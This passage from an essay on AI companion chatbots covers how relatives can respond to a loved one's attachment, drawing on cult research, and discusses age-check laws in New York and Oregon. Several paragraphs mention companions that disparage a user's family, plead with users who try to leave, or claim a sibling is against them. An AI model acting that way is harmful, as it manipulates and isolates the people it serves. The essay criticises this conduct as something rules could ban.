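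Some counselors turned to voluntary conversations that the member could leave at any time. Inform, an information service that Barker founded in Britain in 1988, encourages relatives to keep in touch, learn about the particular group and avoid attacking it. Attacks can backfire, as a mother's angry letter did with the soldier in Oklahoma. Inform's advice is consistent with the field studies, although no trial seems to have tested it.

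Families should find it easier to keep in touch with a chatbot user than with someone who has joined a commune, because the user has usually not moved away. Finding out about the relationship is harder. A woman who expects her brother to laugh at her AI boyfriend will probably not mention the relationship, and then her brother can't notice if she stops seeing friends. Relatives are more likely to learn more if they ask what the companion is like before saying anything about whether it is real.

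A convert's parents could rarely learn exactly what the group's members had told their son, but a chatbot user can show a relative the whole conversation. Reading some of it together would reveal whether the companion disparages the family or encourages the user to visit them. Relatives need an adult user's permission to do this, since a husband who secretly reads his wife's messages gives her a good reason to confide in the chatbot instead of him.

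Arguing about facts may also work better than it did with religious converts, because a user can ask another model the same question. A second model's objections changed the mind of CivAI's spiralist, but that is one case, and a different chatbot might easily have agreed with the user.

The advice doesn't suit psychosis well. A person who has gone days without sleep, hears voices or talks about suicide needs medical help immediately, however good their relationship with their family. Children are different too, because parents can set limits that they couldn't impose on an adult. But a teenager whose parents take away their phone because of a companion may mainly learn to hide their use of companions.

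Acceptance may also involve a trade-off. If a family welcomes a companion, the user has less reason to hide it or withdraw, but also loses a reason to give it up. Acceptance is a good choice for a relative who mainly fears isolation, but a worse one if the user is neglecting a child or spending the rent on the app. In that case, the relative does better to object to that behavior than to ridicule the companion.

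Professional advice is already available. KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* (2026) features Amelia Miller, a human-AI relationship coach who sees danger in relying on chatbots for intimacy. Nobody seems to have measured whether coaching changes how much time clients spend with other people.

### Adults who want a companion

An adult can reasonably object that choosing an AI companion is their own business. Parents who hired deprogrammers were also sure that a loved one could no longer choose freely, yet most of the recruits in Barker's study left without being forced. Companions can also provide real comfort. Participants in Yuan and colleagues' interviews described emotional validation, a safe place to express themselves and growing confidence with other people, along with over-reliance and withdrawal. Someone who lives alone may have no one else to talk to on a given night.

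This objection is strong against rules that remove what adults want from a companion, such as affection or a shared history. The trials offer little support for such rules, since warmer models made almost no difference to social health. The objection is much weaker against rules about how a company keeps its customers. Someone who wants an affectionate companion has not agreed to let it plead with them when they try to leave or tell them their sister is against them. Banning those replies by default would take little away from most users. Adults who enjoy a jealous character in a story could still ask for one, as long as the app lets them leave at once.

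Children have a stronger claim to protection because they have less experience of manipulation and didn't choose the adults around them. But rules for children also affect adults when a company can't tell them apart. New York's second law bars the 12 features for anyone whose age the company has not checked. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, notes that adults may face age checks and asks where ordinary encouragement becomes prohibited flattery. The Business Council of New York State, in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, objected to an earlier draft because the same broad definition would cover general AI tools. According to Gluck, Oregon's restrictions on what chatbots may write to minors could raise free speech problems.

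Age checks will burden some users more than others. A widower in New York who refuses one will get a chatbot that isn't allowed to use what he told it about his wife the day before. Someone who has hidden an AI partner from everyone they know may be especially reluctant to prove their age to the company behind it. To reduce this problem, the law requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them. It also requires them to delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law says otherwise.

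Adults could also set limits for themselves. While calm, a user might set the companion to stop chatting at midnight, never criticize her friends and ask each Sunday whether she has called her mother. These settings would protect her without overriding her judgment, and companies could easily test them. They would help least when a user no longer sees a reason to turn them on.
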